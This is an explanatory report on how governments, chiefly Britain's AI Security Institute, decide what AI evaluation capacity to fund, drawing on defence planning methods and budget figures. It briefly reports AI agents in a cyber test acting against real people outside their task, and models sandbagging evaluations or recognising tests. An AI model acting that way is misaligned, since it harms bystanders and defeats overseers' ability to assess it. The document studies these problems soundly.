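# How governments decide what AI evaluation and safety capacity to fund

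## What governments pay for, and why the choice is hard

Since 2023, several governments have funded public teams to test the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries besides Britain with similar bodies, including France and Japan. These teams mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well safeguards restrain it. Ministers use the results to learn, for instance, how much a new model could help someone break into a hospital's network or make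 a pathogen.

Governments have to commit money early because teams, tests and laboratories take time to build. A finance ministry must choose among them before anyone knows which dangers will matter or how fast the models will improve.

### The parts of evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity means the staff, tests, computing power, secure facilities and access to models that let a government run evaluations and understand the results. The AI Security Institute, for example, lists on its website more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of national computing, access to leading models before their release, and more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

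Everything else depends on the staff, who have to design each test and interpret surprising results. AISI recruits from the same small pool of people as the AI companies but, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, pays less.

A test of an AI model can be a large system. For hacking, AISI began with public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute moved on because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and left out most of the monitoring that a real defender would run. AISI now builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model has to carry an attack through from first access to the end. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Tests also become less useful once most models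 score near the top, because they no longer separate the stronger models from the weaker ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem saturation in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

Once a test has been built, running it can be cheap. OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve Zero Energy, at a cost of $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A dozen runs would cost about $2,000. Computing power is a bigger expense when researchers train or modify models themselves, as some safety research requires.

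Secure facilities are easy to leave out of a budget. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's response. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. The work took several teams and help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, and most evaluations could resume only around 1 October.

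Money alone cannot secure access to unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that both companies might keep new models from the institute, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. Access had not ended altogether, since by 1 December AISI had published results from testing two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

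These parts have different lead times, meaning the time between the decision to fund a test or team and the day it can be used. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Staff probably take longer, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. AISI already had a team when those five months began, and a government starting from nothing would also need time to recruit. Large computers are slow to build too, but AISI avoids that wait by using a national programme. Access requires no construction, but the company that grants it can withdraw it in a day.

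### Three decisions inside one budget

A government that funds AI evaluation and safety work decides how much to spend in total, which dangers to cover, and whether to do the work itself, buy it or give grants for it. Public announcements tend to combine these three decisions.

In the British Budget of October 2026, the government put protection from AI threats in the same package as support for home-grown AI firms, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The sums listed in Professional Security's *Budget comments* include an additional £120 million for AISI, £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, and £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

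The £165 million is for biology alone, while the £120 million goes to an institute that studies many dangers at once, so the list should not be read as a ranking of dangers with biology first. Much of what AISI pays for is general capacity, which means evaluation capacity usable against many threats rather than a test built for one. For example, the salary of an engineer who maintains the software on which every team runs its tests can't be assigned to a single danger. The list also mixes testing with defence, and a country can spend heavily on protecting its networks and still know little about what the next model will be able to do to them.

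After setting a budget, governments still have to decide who should do the work. When a government builds a test in-house, its own staff keep the knowledge, but it first has to find people who can do the work. A contractor may already have the specialists, but officials still need enough expertise to write the specification and notice poor work. Grants bring in ideas that officials would not have thought to commission, but give them less control over what is delivered and when. In practice, governments combine these approaches. AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the security design.

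Companies can also supply capacity in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models in the biosecurity work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits' maximum face value exceeds the public money for the same initiative. They let the government do more with its budget, but also make it more dependent on firms whose products it is supposed to examine.

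### Likelihood times harm

Officials usually rank public dangers by expected harm, which is the estimated likelihood of an event in a given year multiplied by the estimated damage if it happens. Governments weigh likelihood and impact this way in national risk assessments, the lists of dangers they keep for emergency planning. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI companies do the same with risk matrices, which are grids that sort dangers by likelihood and impact.

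In an invented example, a government worries about two dangers. A wave of AI-assisted fraud has a 10% chance of happening in any year and would cost £200 million. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid has a 0.5% chance and would cost £10 billion.

- Fraud: 0.10 × £200 million = £20 million of expected harm a year.
- Grid attack: 0.005 × £10 billion = £50 million a year.

The grid attack ranks higher although it is twenty times less likely. But the choice of what to fund also depends on how much the spending would reduce each risk. If £5 million of testing would halve the fraud risk but cut the grid risk by only a tenth, it would prevent £10 million of expected harm from fraud or £5 million from a grid attack, so fraud testing would be the better purchase.

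Experts might disagree about the yearly chance of a grid attack, with one putting it at 0.01% and another at 2%. Expected harm would then be either £1 million, far below fraud, or £200 million, far above it. Averaging the two estimates doesn't settle the ranking. The ordinary mean is about 1%, which gives £100 million and puts the grid first. The geometric mean, a common way to average numbers that differ by large factors, is about 0.14%, which gives £14 million and puts fraud first. The budget therefore depends on the choice of averaging formula, which isn't based on any fact about power grids or AI.

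Disagreement among experts about the chance of a grid attack doesn't always affect how the two dangers rank. The dangers rank equally when that chance is 0.2%. If every expert put it above 0.2%, the ranking would be the same whichever estimate was used. Disagreement becomes a problem when competent people defend estimates on both sides of 0.2%.

Ranking risks by probability times damage also requires an estimate of the damage, which past events can't supply for a harm without precedent. The usual example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues describe experts who find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others reply that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. An official who enters a large enough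 figure for the damage will rank loss of control above every other danger at almost any probability, while one who enters no figure will leave it off the list.

Governments deciding what AI evaluation and safety capacity to fund face what planners call deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. A casino does not face deep uncertainty, because it knows the odds of roulette even though it cannot predict the next spin. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, and governments that wait for better evidence may leave the public exposed. Defence ministries met a similar problem long ago, and some responded with capability-based planning, which means funding, within a budget, the abilities they would need across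 many possible situations.

### What an evaluation can tell a planner

Evaluations do less to supply the missing probabilities than their scores suggest. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) gave an early explanation in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argued that a test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper bound. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the tester may not have found the way to bring it out.

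Their best example comes from software security. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Another team then put the same model inside better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. Without any retraining, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A budget officer who judged the danger by the 5% figure would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of about 14, or 20 with repeated attempts.

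Predicting the next model's abilities is harder still. Developers look for precursors, weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be shorter than the gap between tests, or that both may appear together. They add that a model might deliberately underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging, and that evaluators test only for the dangers they have thought of.

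Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, but a broader group, Bengio and colleagues, reached much the same view of the evidence fourteen months later. They write that a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The two groups differ on how permanent the problem is. Barnett and Thiergart hold that more thorough testing cannot remove these limits as long as evaluators judge models by observed behaviour alone. Bengio and colleagues treat evaluation as an immature science, and mention new tests that reduce evasive behaviour without eliminating it.

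They also describe the opposite error, which matters just as much to anyone with a fixed budget. Many tests make a model look more capable than it is. A model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, and good scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Even as a lower bound, then, a good score shows only that the model can do the task the evaluator set, which may not be the task the ministry is worried about.

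*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and better scaffolding or a larger budget might well have improved it. But the range had no human defenders, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, as Help Net Security reported. The result may therefore understate what the models can do while overstating their chances against a well-defended company.

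A failed test is still evidence about how dangerous a model is. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed Zero Energy on every attempt, and it would be unreasonable to conclude that it is probably as dangerous as its successors. Repeated failure under serious effort should lower one's estimate of the danger, but how far depends on how good the testers were. Bengio and colleagues note that testers with little access or few resources are particularly likely to miss flaws. A government that underfunds its evaluators will therefore tend to receive reassuring results, and may take them as a reason to keep the funding low.

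Timing also makes the choice hard. Barnett and Thiergart say an evaluation can mark the latest point at which somebody must act. If the next test takes five months to build, a ministry that waits for an alarming result before funding it will be at least five months late, and models can improve a lot in that time. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

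The cases below cover the planning method from defence, the budgets of the British and American institutes, threats that are hard to define, an expert ranking of research areas, a European tender, purchases made in stages, and the British cyber tests. In each, somebody had to commit money on evidence of this quality, and their assumptions about the future matter as much as their purchases.

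## A method from defence: planning by capability instead of by threat

In 2001 the US Department of Defense made capability-based planning a core concept in its Quadrennial Defense Review, a periodic statement of strategy. *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (Davis, 2002) set out how to do it. Paul Davis was an analyst at RAND, a non-profit research organisation whose clients include the Pentagon.

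### From two wars to many

For nearly four decades before 2001, American planners sized their forces against what they called a bounding threat. They specified one or two wars in detail, including the enemy, the days of warning and the forces on each side, and assumed that forces able to win those wars could handle any others. Davis calls this a trick that worked reasonably well for many years. The Soviet Union threatened the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so preparing for it produced forces of almost every kind.

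After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon planned for two smaller wars instead, an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and a North Korean invasion of the South. During the 1990s its planners assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean armies than seemed likely. Davis agreed that the United States needed large forces, but he thought it needed them mainly because its commitments around the world were so varied.

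Planning for a few fixed wars was also less cautious than it looked. The official scenarios assumed a huge invading army, which is hard to stop but also hard to hide, so defenders would have useful warning. The scenarios also let planners count on well-stocked bases nearby. A force that passed this test could still lose to a smaller, sudden attack somewhere without such bases. AI evaluations can have the same fault, as the lack of human defenders in Zero Energy showed.

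Davis defines capability-based planning as planning under uncertainty to provide abilities that suit many different challenges, "while working within an economic framework that necessitates choice". He starts the analysis from uncertainty, which earlier planners had treated as a nuisance to deal with at the end. The definition also includes the budget, so a wish list of useful abilities does not count as a plan.

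Davis considers the common contrast between this method and planning against threats a distraction. He writes that nobody seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year to insure against the abstract possibility of some threat somewhere. Planners using the method still study wars with Iraq and North Korea, but they stop treating one or two versions of those wars as the standard every purchase must meet. *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), a review for the US Navy by the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, also concluded that the older analysis was flawed more because it relied on single scenarios than because it used threats.

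### Setting out the situations

Davis begins with a long list of possible events. His list has fifteen entries, from a Chinese attack on Taiwan to a war between India and Pakistan in which the American role is unclear. He calls this step easy and useful mainly for stretching the imagination, because an entry such as "North Korea invades South Korea" leaves out nearly everything that decides the outcome.

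Planners therefore take each entry and vary the details. Davis sorts these into six groups:

- the political background, including allies and warning time
- each side's aims and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how well those forces actually fight
- terrain and weather
- the remaining assumptions in the model, such as how fast an army moves

The definition of success can also vary, since halting an invasion early is harder than halting it eventually. Davis calls the set of all combinations of these details a scenario space. Analysts who explore it often find that which war it is matters less than the details. For example, the forces available in the first few days can matter more than the total number of divisions.

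A full list of the abilities needed in all these situations would be enormous. Davis shortens it by leaving out whatever the armed services will develop without the defence secretary's attention. He says it would be silly for the secretary to spend time urging the Air Force to be able to control the skies, and that the secretary should concentrate on a few hard missions the services would otherwise neglect. A government funding AI tests could apply the same filter by leaving out tests that AI companies will run well and publish anyway.

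### Testing each option

The next step is to test each possible purchase across the scenario space. In Davis's main example, American aircraft and missiles have to halt an armoured invasion within 100 km, a distance that fits the depth of Kuwait. The result depends on five quantities: the attacker's speed, how many vehicles the defenders must destroy before the attack stops, how many days pass before aircraft can get through the air defences, how many vehicles each aircraft destroys in a day, and how many aircraft are in place when the war starts.

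The defenders met the goal only when the attacker advanced at no more than about 35 km a day and gave up after losing 1,000 vehicles. The aircraft also had to get through within a day, and the equivalent of at least 100 F-16 fighters had to destroy four or more vehicles each per day.

If air defences keep the aircraft away for five days, an army moving at 35 km a day covers 175 km before the first strike, so no number of extra aircraft can meet the 100 km goal. A planner who tested only a one-day delay might have bought more aircraft, but testing both delays points towards weapons that can strike from beyond the reach of air defences, or a permanent joint headquarters that can act at once.

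This step produces a map of where an option works, might work, and fails. Davis draws one for a proposed fast-moving strike force. Without the strike force, an American ground intervention would almost surely fail unless troops deployed well before the invasion, even against a fairly small enemy. With it, a later intervention could succeed if other conditions were good, for example if the local ally was competent. Many situations on his map move from "failure likely" to "success possible", a change that an average score for one standard war would not show.

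### Choosing within a budget

To decide how much of each ability to buy, which the map leaves open, Davis treats the options as a portfolio and asks where the next billion dollars would do the most good. He illustrates this with a scorecard of made-up figures. He marks each option out of ten on four counts: one class of war (a third of the weight), a second class of war (a sixth), the management of the forces (a quarter), and the effect on allies and potential enemies (a quarter). Existing forces score 5.0.

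| Option | Weighted score | Extra cost ($bn) | Score per $bn (Davis) | Gain over 5.0 per $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small smart bombs | 6.2 | 0.05 | 123 | 23 |
| Permanent joint headquarters | 6.8 | 0.25 | 27 | 7.0 |
| Support for independent brigades | 7.1 | 0.30 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Extra F-22 fighter squadron | 6.2 | 0.60 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Command and surveillance package 1 | 6.4 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Command and surveillance package 2 | 7.0 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.0 |

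The small bombs and the fighter squadron earn the same score, but the squadron costs twelve times as much. For the price of the squadron, a government could buy all three options above it. Davis's ratio divides an option's whole score, including the 5.0 that existing forces already earn, by its cost. The last column counts only the improvement over that 5.0. The order stays the same, but the headquarters and the brigades become almost equal, so a small change in either score could reverse their order.

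Davis admits there is no rigorous way to set the marks or the weights. He suggests filling in the scorecard several times, from about three points of view that serious people hold. One view might be that readiness for wars that could start next year matters most, and another that new technology does. Some purchases will rank high every time, and Davis thinks these are so valuable that officials would be embarrassed not to fund them. They are often dull items that no department champions, such as spare parts for transport aircraft.

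Probabilities are of limited use in deciding how much of an ability is enough. Davis points out that some wars are unlikely because the United States could win them. Cutting forces because such a war is unlikely might make it more likely. Similarly, a public test could find a hole in an AI model's safeguards, and the company could fix it before anyone used it in an attack. The test may then look like a waste of money because no attack happened.

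The method also favours parts that people can combine in different ways, which Davis calls building blocks. Davis warns that an organisation must not only own these parts but also practise putting them together quickly. In AI evaluation, the nearest equivalent to building blocks is general capacity.

### Robust decision making

A person can fill in a scorecard for six options, but cannot work through thousands of possible futures by hand. Robust decision making uses computers to do this, and does not rely on a single best forecast. Lempert and Popper, two RAND analysts, trace the method to work they began in the early 1990s. They describe it as a search for actions that would do a reasonable job, compared with the alternatives, in a very wide range of futures.

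The method is meant for deep uncertainty. *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (Davis, 2012) uses this term for situations in which people may not know the probabilities, which model describes the problem, or how to value the outcomes.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the process as a loop:

1. Decision-makers state their goals, the choices open to them and what they are unsure of.
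2. Analysts run computer models many times, each run showing how one policy performs in one plausible future.
3. They search the results for groups of futures in which a policy fails.
4. Decision-makers weigh the trade-offs, or go back to the start with a new policy designed to avoid those failures.

*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies this to a real type of purchase, the mix of bombs and missiles that American aircraft carry. A mix that suits one war may leave the forces short in the next, and nobody knows which wars will come or how much money there will be. The researchers built a fast model that assigns weapons to targets. They used it in a program that generated many thousands of possible futures, each with twenty years of military campaigns, and tested competing purchasing strategies against them.

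One strategy worked well across a wide range of those futures. Its success depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for replacing stocks after each campaign. Studying a single war would not have revealed this, because the need to restock appears only when another war follows. Governments that buy AI tests face a similar problem when tests saturate, and how they replace tests may matter as much as which ones they buy first.

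Lempert and colleagues offered the study as a proof of concept. It shows that the method can produce a usable answer about weapons, but the answer depends on the model, and the method cannot test a strategy against futures the program never generates. Armed forces know a good deal about how many bombs it takes to destroy a target, but there is no comparably trusted model of how much harm a given AI test prevents. Thousands of computer runs on that question could make guesses look more precise than they are.

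Three years later, RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed methods for a new US Air Force planning office and concluded that this family of techniques could suit the office's needs best.

### An invented example for AI tests

All of these works concern armed forces. None documents a public body using capability-based planning or robust decision making to choose AI evaluations, so applying the methods there is an analogy and has no track record. The following invented example shows how it would work.

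A government can buy one of three packages: tests for biological danger, tests for cyber danger, or general capacity. It does not know which danger will matter most over the next few years. Officials give each package three scores out of 100, for how useful it would be if the danger that matters most turns out to be cyber, biological, or one that nobody foresaw.

| Package | Cyber leads | Biology leads | Unforeseen danger leads |
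|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tests | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Cyber tests | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| General capacity | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose the officials put the probabilities at 0.6 for cyber, 0.3 for biology and 0.1 for an unforeseen danger. The expected score of the cyber tests is then 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 62, slightly higher than the 60 for general capacity and well above the 40 for biology tests.

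A colleague prefers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected scores become 55 for cyber tests, 60 for general capacity and 39 for biology tests, so general capacity ranks first. The two officials hardly disagree, since the colleague has only moved a tenth of the probability from cyber danger to surprises.

Cyber tests score 90 if cyber is the leading danger and 20 otherwise, so they beat general capacity only when the probability of that is above about 57%. Few people could justify an estimate of 60% over one of 55% for a question like this, yet the two estimates lead to different choices.

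The government can compare the packages without probabilities by calculating regret, which is the gap between the result of the option it chose and the best result it could have had in the situation that arose. If it buys cyber tests and biological danger turns out to be the main threat, it gets 20 when it could have had 90, a regret of 70.

| Package | Regret if cyber leads | Regret if biology leads | Regret if unforeseen danger leads | Largest regret |
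|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tests | 70 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| Cyber tests | 0 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| General capacity | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret would buy general capacity. It gives up the chance of a 90 but avoids a 10 or a 20.

This rule ignores probabilities even when people know something about them, which is a serious weakness. If the chance of cyber danger leading were 95%, with 4% for biology and 1% for a surprise, the cyber tests would have an expected score of 86.5. The regret rule would still pick general capacity, which scores 60. The rule makes sense when the probabilities are close to guesswork, but it can sacrifice a lot of expected score when they are better known.

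The scores are judgements, and the most doubtful is the 60 for general capacity against an unforeseen danger, because nobody can test a team against a danger that nobody has thought of. If the true figure were below 35, cyber tests would be the best choice under the second set of probabilities as well as the first. The regret rule would still favour general capacity, even if it were useless against surprises, because neither specialised package scores above 20 there. In this example, the regret argument therefore depends on general capacity being fairly good against the two known dangers. Officials can at least examine that claim, for instance by checking how a general team performed on past cyber and biology work.

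The example also leaves out mixtures. A real government could buy some general capacity and a few specialised tests, and would compare several such combinations the way Davis compares portfolios.

### How the method fared at the Pentagon

The department found it easier to adopt the idea than to change how it spent money. In 2005 the National Research Council noted that the government still had no official definition of capability-based planning, and used Davis's. It described how armed services had used fixed scenarios to protect their existing forces and to argue for particular ships or aircraft. Guidance from senior leaders tended to arrive late and to take no account of budget limits. Staff would cite it on their briefing slides and then disregard it when they drew up options.

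The review recommended that planners compare distinct options across many scenarios, state the risks plainly, and accept more risk in some areas to pay for new capabilities in others. The last recommendation is probably the hardest to follow, because some part of the organisation loses funding.

By then the Pentagon was using the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), a formal process begun in 2003, to decide which capabilities the forces needed as a whole. A council of senior officers reviewed the gaps in what the forces could do and confirmed which needs were genuine. According to a 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, the council then made recommendations to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The chairman advised the defence secretary on what to fund, and the individual services took the confirmed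 needs into account in their own budget plans.

GAO's audit *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) concluded that JCIDS had not effectively ranked needs for the forces as a whole. Almost 70% of the proposals GAO examined came from the individual services, with little involvement from the joint commands that plan and run military operations. The Defense Business Board (2008), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the requirements process "neither effective nor adequate" for dealing with joint needs in time.

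In 2009, Congress passed a law requiring the council to ensure that its reviews considered trade-offs among cost, schedule and performance, and requiring GAO to check. GAO reported the results in *DOD Weapon Systems: Missed Trade-off Opportunities During Requirements Reviews* (2011).

Part of the explanation is how large organisations handle scenarios. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, describes how the Pentagon's approved scenarios came out of long negotiations among the services and offices. Once they had agreed on a set, nobody wanted to reopen it, partly because a new assumption might threaten some service's programme. Uncertainties the negotiators had left out then disappeared from later planning, so scenarios meant to widen people's thinking ended up narrowing it. Fitzsimmons, in a monograph on Pentagon scenario planning, likewise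 blames a mixture of uncertainty, complexity and the department's bureaucracy.

On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to "disestablish" JCIDS within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. A 7 November memorandum from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), states that the review of JCIDS is complete and directs a significant reform. The law firm Wiley, in *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, reads the memorandum as beginning the abolition of JCIDS, so its article confirms the decision but not that the abolition was completed.

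The reform gives the services back the power to set their own requirements. It also keeps something close to Davis's short list of hard missions, since the council of senior officers will identify and rank "Key Operational Problems" every year. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Pentagon kills JCIDS in sweeping reform* that a new senior board would tie requirements directly to budgets. Speed was a main aim, but one service official asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform*, 2025).

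This history is stronger evidence against the Pentagon's process than against Davis's method. He wanted one group of people to compare options across many situations and choose among them within a budget. Under JCIDS, a council confirmed needs and the services then made their own spending plans, so the hardest part of the method fell to services with their own programmes to defend. But a method that works only in an unusually disciplined organisation is of limited use to governments, and this history gives little reason to expect that discipline to develop by itself.

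### Whether uncertainty can justify anything

Davis says that planning must force a choice within a budget, and he rejects what he calls a "blank-check policy" of preparing for anything that might conceivably arise. This addresses the objection that planners who take every possible danger seriously can defend every purchase. For example, if an aircraft does badly in one war, its supporters can think of another in which it would be essential.

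In Davis's scorecard, an extra squadron of F-22s would improve the forces but ranks below three cheaper options. Separately, he suggests that some number of F-22s may be critical, but that larger purchases would add little for their price because the aircraft matters most early in a campaign. Under his method, a purchase's supporters have to show that it would do more good than other uses of the same money, not just that it might be useful someday.

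However, a budget limits only the total, and people with a favourite project can still adjust the scores to favour it. Davis describes analysts who find that an attractive system ranks poorly, then decide that the unlikely situations in which it excels are so important that its rivals deserve lower marks. The system then returns to the list. Davis accepts that result because everyone now better understands the reasons for the purchase, but a sceptic could fairly call it the abuse that the budget was supposed to prevent.

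Changing a score after seeing the ranking can be honest, since the first score may have been wrong. The change deserves more trust when the people making it gain nothing from the result. Davis says success depends partly on an objective and powerful organisation controlling the analysis, and on leaders who will decide without proof or consensus. The services sponsored most of the proposals, GAO found, so that independence was hard to secure.

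AI institutes could run into the same trouble with general capacity, because it has some use against almost any danger. In the invented example, the 60s would probably come from the staff who hoped to spend the money. A finance ministry could have outsiders do the scoring and ask which cyber or biology tests the institute would give up to pay for general capacity. If the institute would give up none, it is asking for a larger budget and has not yet made the choice Davis's method requires.

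## The UK AI Security Institute's budget, 2023 to 2026

In October 2025 the British government planned to give AISI £60 million a year until 2030. Less than a year later it added £120 million, half the total of the four-year plan. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so DSIT must first win its budget from the Treasury, and AISI must then win a share of it.

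### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers based it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's covid vaccines. At first they wanted it to help Britain build and adopt such models as well as make them safe. By November, when it became the AI Safety Institute, its main job was to test models that others had built.

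The government had therefore committed the money before deciding what it was for. People who understand frontier models are useful for either job, so this was less reckless than it sounds. In the institute's founding paper, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024/25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much.

| Decision | Sum | Period |
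|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100m | Initial funding for the taskforce |
| Budget for 2025/26 | £66m | One year |
| Plan of October 2025 | £240m | £60m a year, 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| Announcement of October 2026 | £120m extra | None given |

### A new name and a narrower remit

Ministers renamed the institute in February 2025. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. He said it focused on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on free speech or deciding what counts as bias. Kyle also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said AISI would test models from any country, whether or not they could be downloaded.

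The claim of continuity is only partly convincing. The 2023 founding paper listed AI's effects on society among the things the institute would evaluate, alongside dangerous abilities and loss of control. Some of that work survived the change of name. The AI Security Institute's website still lists research on how AI could influence people's views and on how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors. It also lists several areas, such as alignment and control, that deal with how a model itself behaves rather than with criminals who use it, the danger Kyle mentioned near the end of his statement.

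Kyle said he left out bias because DSIT handled it elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge competition and its work on AI assurance. Davis similarly advised the Pentagon to leave out whatever somebody else would do anyway. This approach works only if the other programmes have enough money, and Kyle gave no figures for them or for the new criminal misuse team. AISI took on this extra work shortly before DSIT planned a smaller annual budget for the institute, so unless the team found savings, some other part of AISI would have to shrink.

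### How a spending review set the figure

British departments get most of their money through spending reviews. Each department bids for several years of funding, Treasury officials challenge the bids, and the Chancellor sets each department separate limits for day-to-day spending and investment. Departments then divide the money among their own programmes. Research counts as investment, and the June 2025 review set investment budgets up to 2029/30, which is why AISI's plan runs that far. The Chancellor can add money between reviews in the annual Budget.

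The UK government described the 2025 review as the first "zero-based" one in nearly 18 years, meaning that departments had to justify their whole budget, not just changes from the previous year. The stated priorities were security, health and the economy. AISI could claim to serve security, but its £240 million came out of the £2 billion set aside for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That plan was mainly about growth. The same £2 billion had to pay for a twentyfold expansion of national AI computing and up to £500 million for a unit to back British AI companies. AISI has priority access to the computers, so it benefits from more of the plan than its 12% share of the money.

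DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures on 30 October. AISI's budget would fall from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in 2026/27, a cut of 9%, and then stay at that level. Over the same four years, the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, would rise by 13%. Britain's contribution to European Union programmes is the only other line in the table that ends lower than it started.

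If the figures are in cash terms, as British budgets normally are, inflation would reduce their value further. With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, which is 16% less than AISI had that year. Yet DSIT said in a footnote that the funding reflected "planned activity to maintain current operations".

By contrast, DSIT planned to raise the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research in the hope of scientific breakthroughs, from £184 million to £400 million. In a footnote, DSIT promised to look for ways to increase ARIA's allocation in any year if new investment opportunities arose. It made no similar promise for AISI. In June, the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged "at least £1bn" to ARIA but a fixed £240 million to AISI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

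AISI's figure could still change despite the footnotes, because DSIT called all its numbers a guide and kept the right to move money between programmes, including towards work that would "drive growth or deliver impact". A testing institute might qualify as delivering impact. But officials had a standing instruction to look for reasons to spend more on ARIA, and they had no such instruction for AISI.

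A flat budget is defensible because it gives an institute the certainty it needs to hire people, and the Treasury can add money once the need is clearer. But hiring takes time, so if ministers approve more money only after something has gone wrong, the new staff will arrive later still. The October 2025 plan assumed, in effect, that an institute of about the same size would be adequate for whatever models existed in 2030.

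### Putting a value on harm that does not happen

The Treasury's Green Book, its guidance on judging proposals, sets out a business case in five parts. Officials must show that the proposal serves a policy aim, that it offers good value to society compared with the alternatives, that suppliers can deliver it, that the department can afford it, and that somebody can manage it. The alternatives must include carrying on as before.

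Officials put a money value on costs and benefits where they can, and describe the rest. They also discount those that fall in the future. At the Green Book's standard rate of 3.5% a year, £1 billion of harm avoided in ten years' time counts as about £709 million today.

DSIT argues that each pound of public research spending produces £8 of net benefits in the long run. At that rate, AISI's £240 million would produce about £1.9 billion. But the £8 figure is an average across all public research, most of which aims to discover or make something. AISI is supposed to help prevent attacks and accidents, and nobody can observe the ones it prevents.

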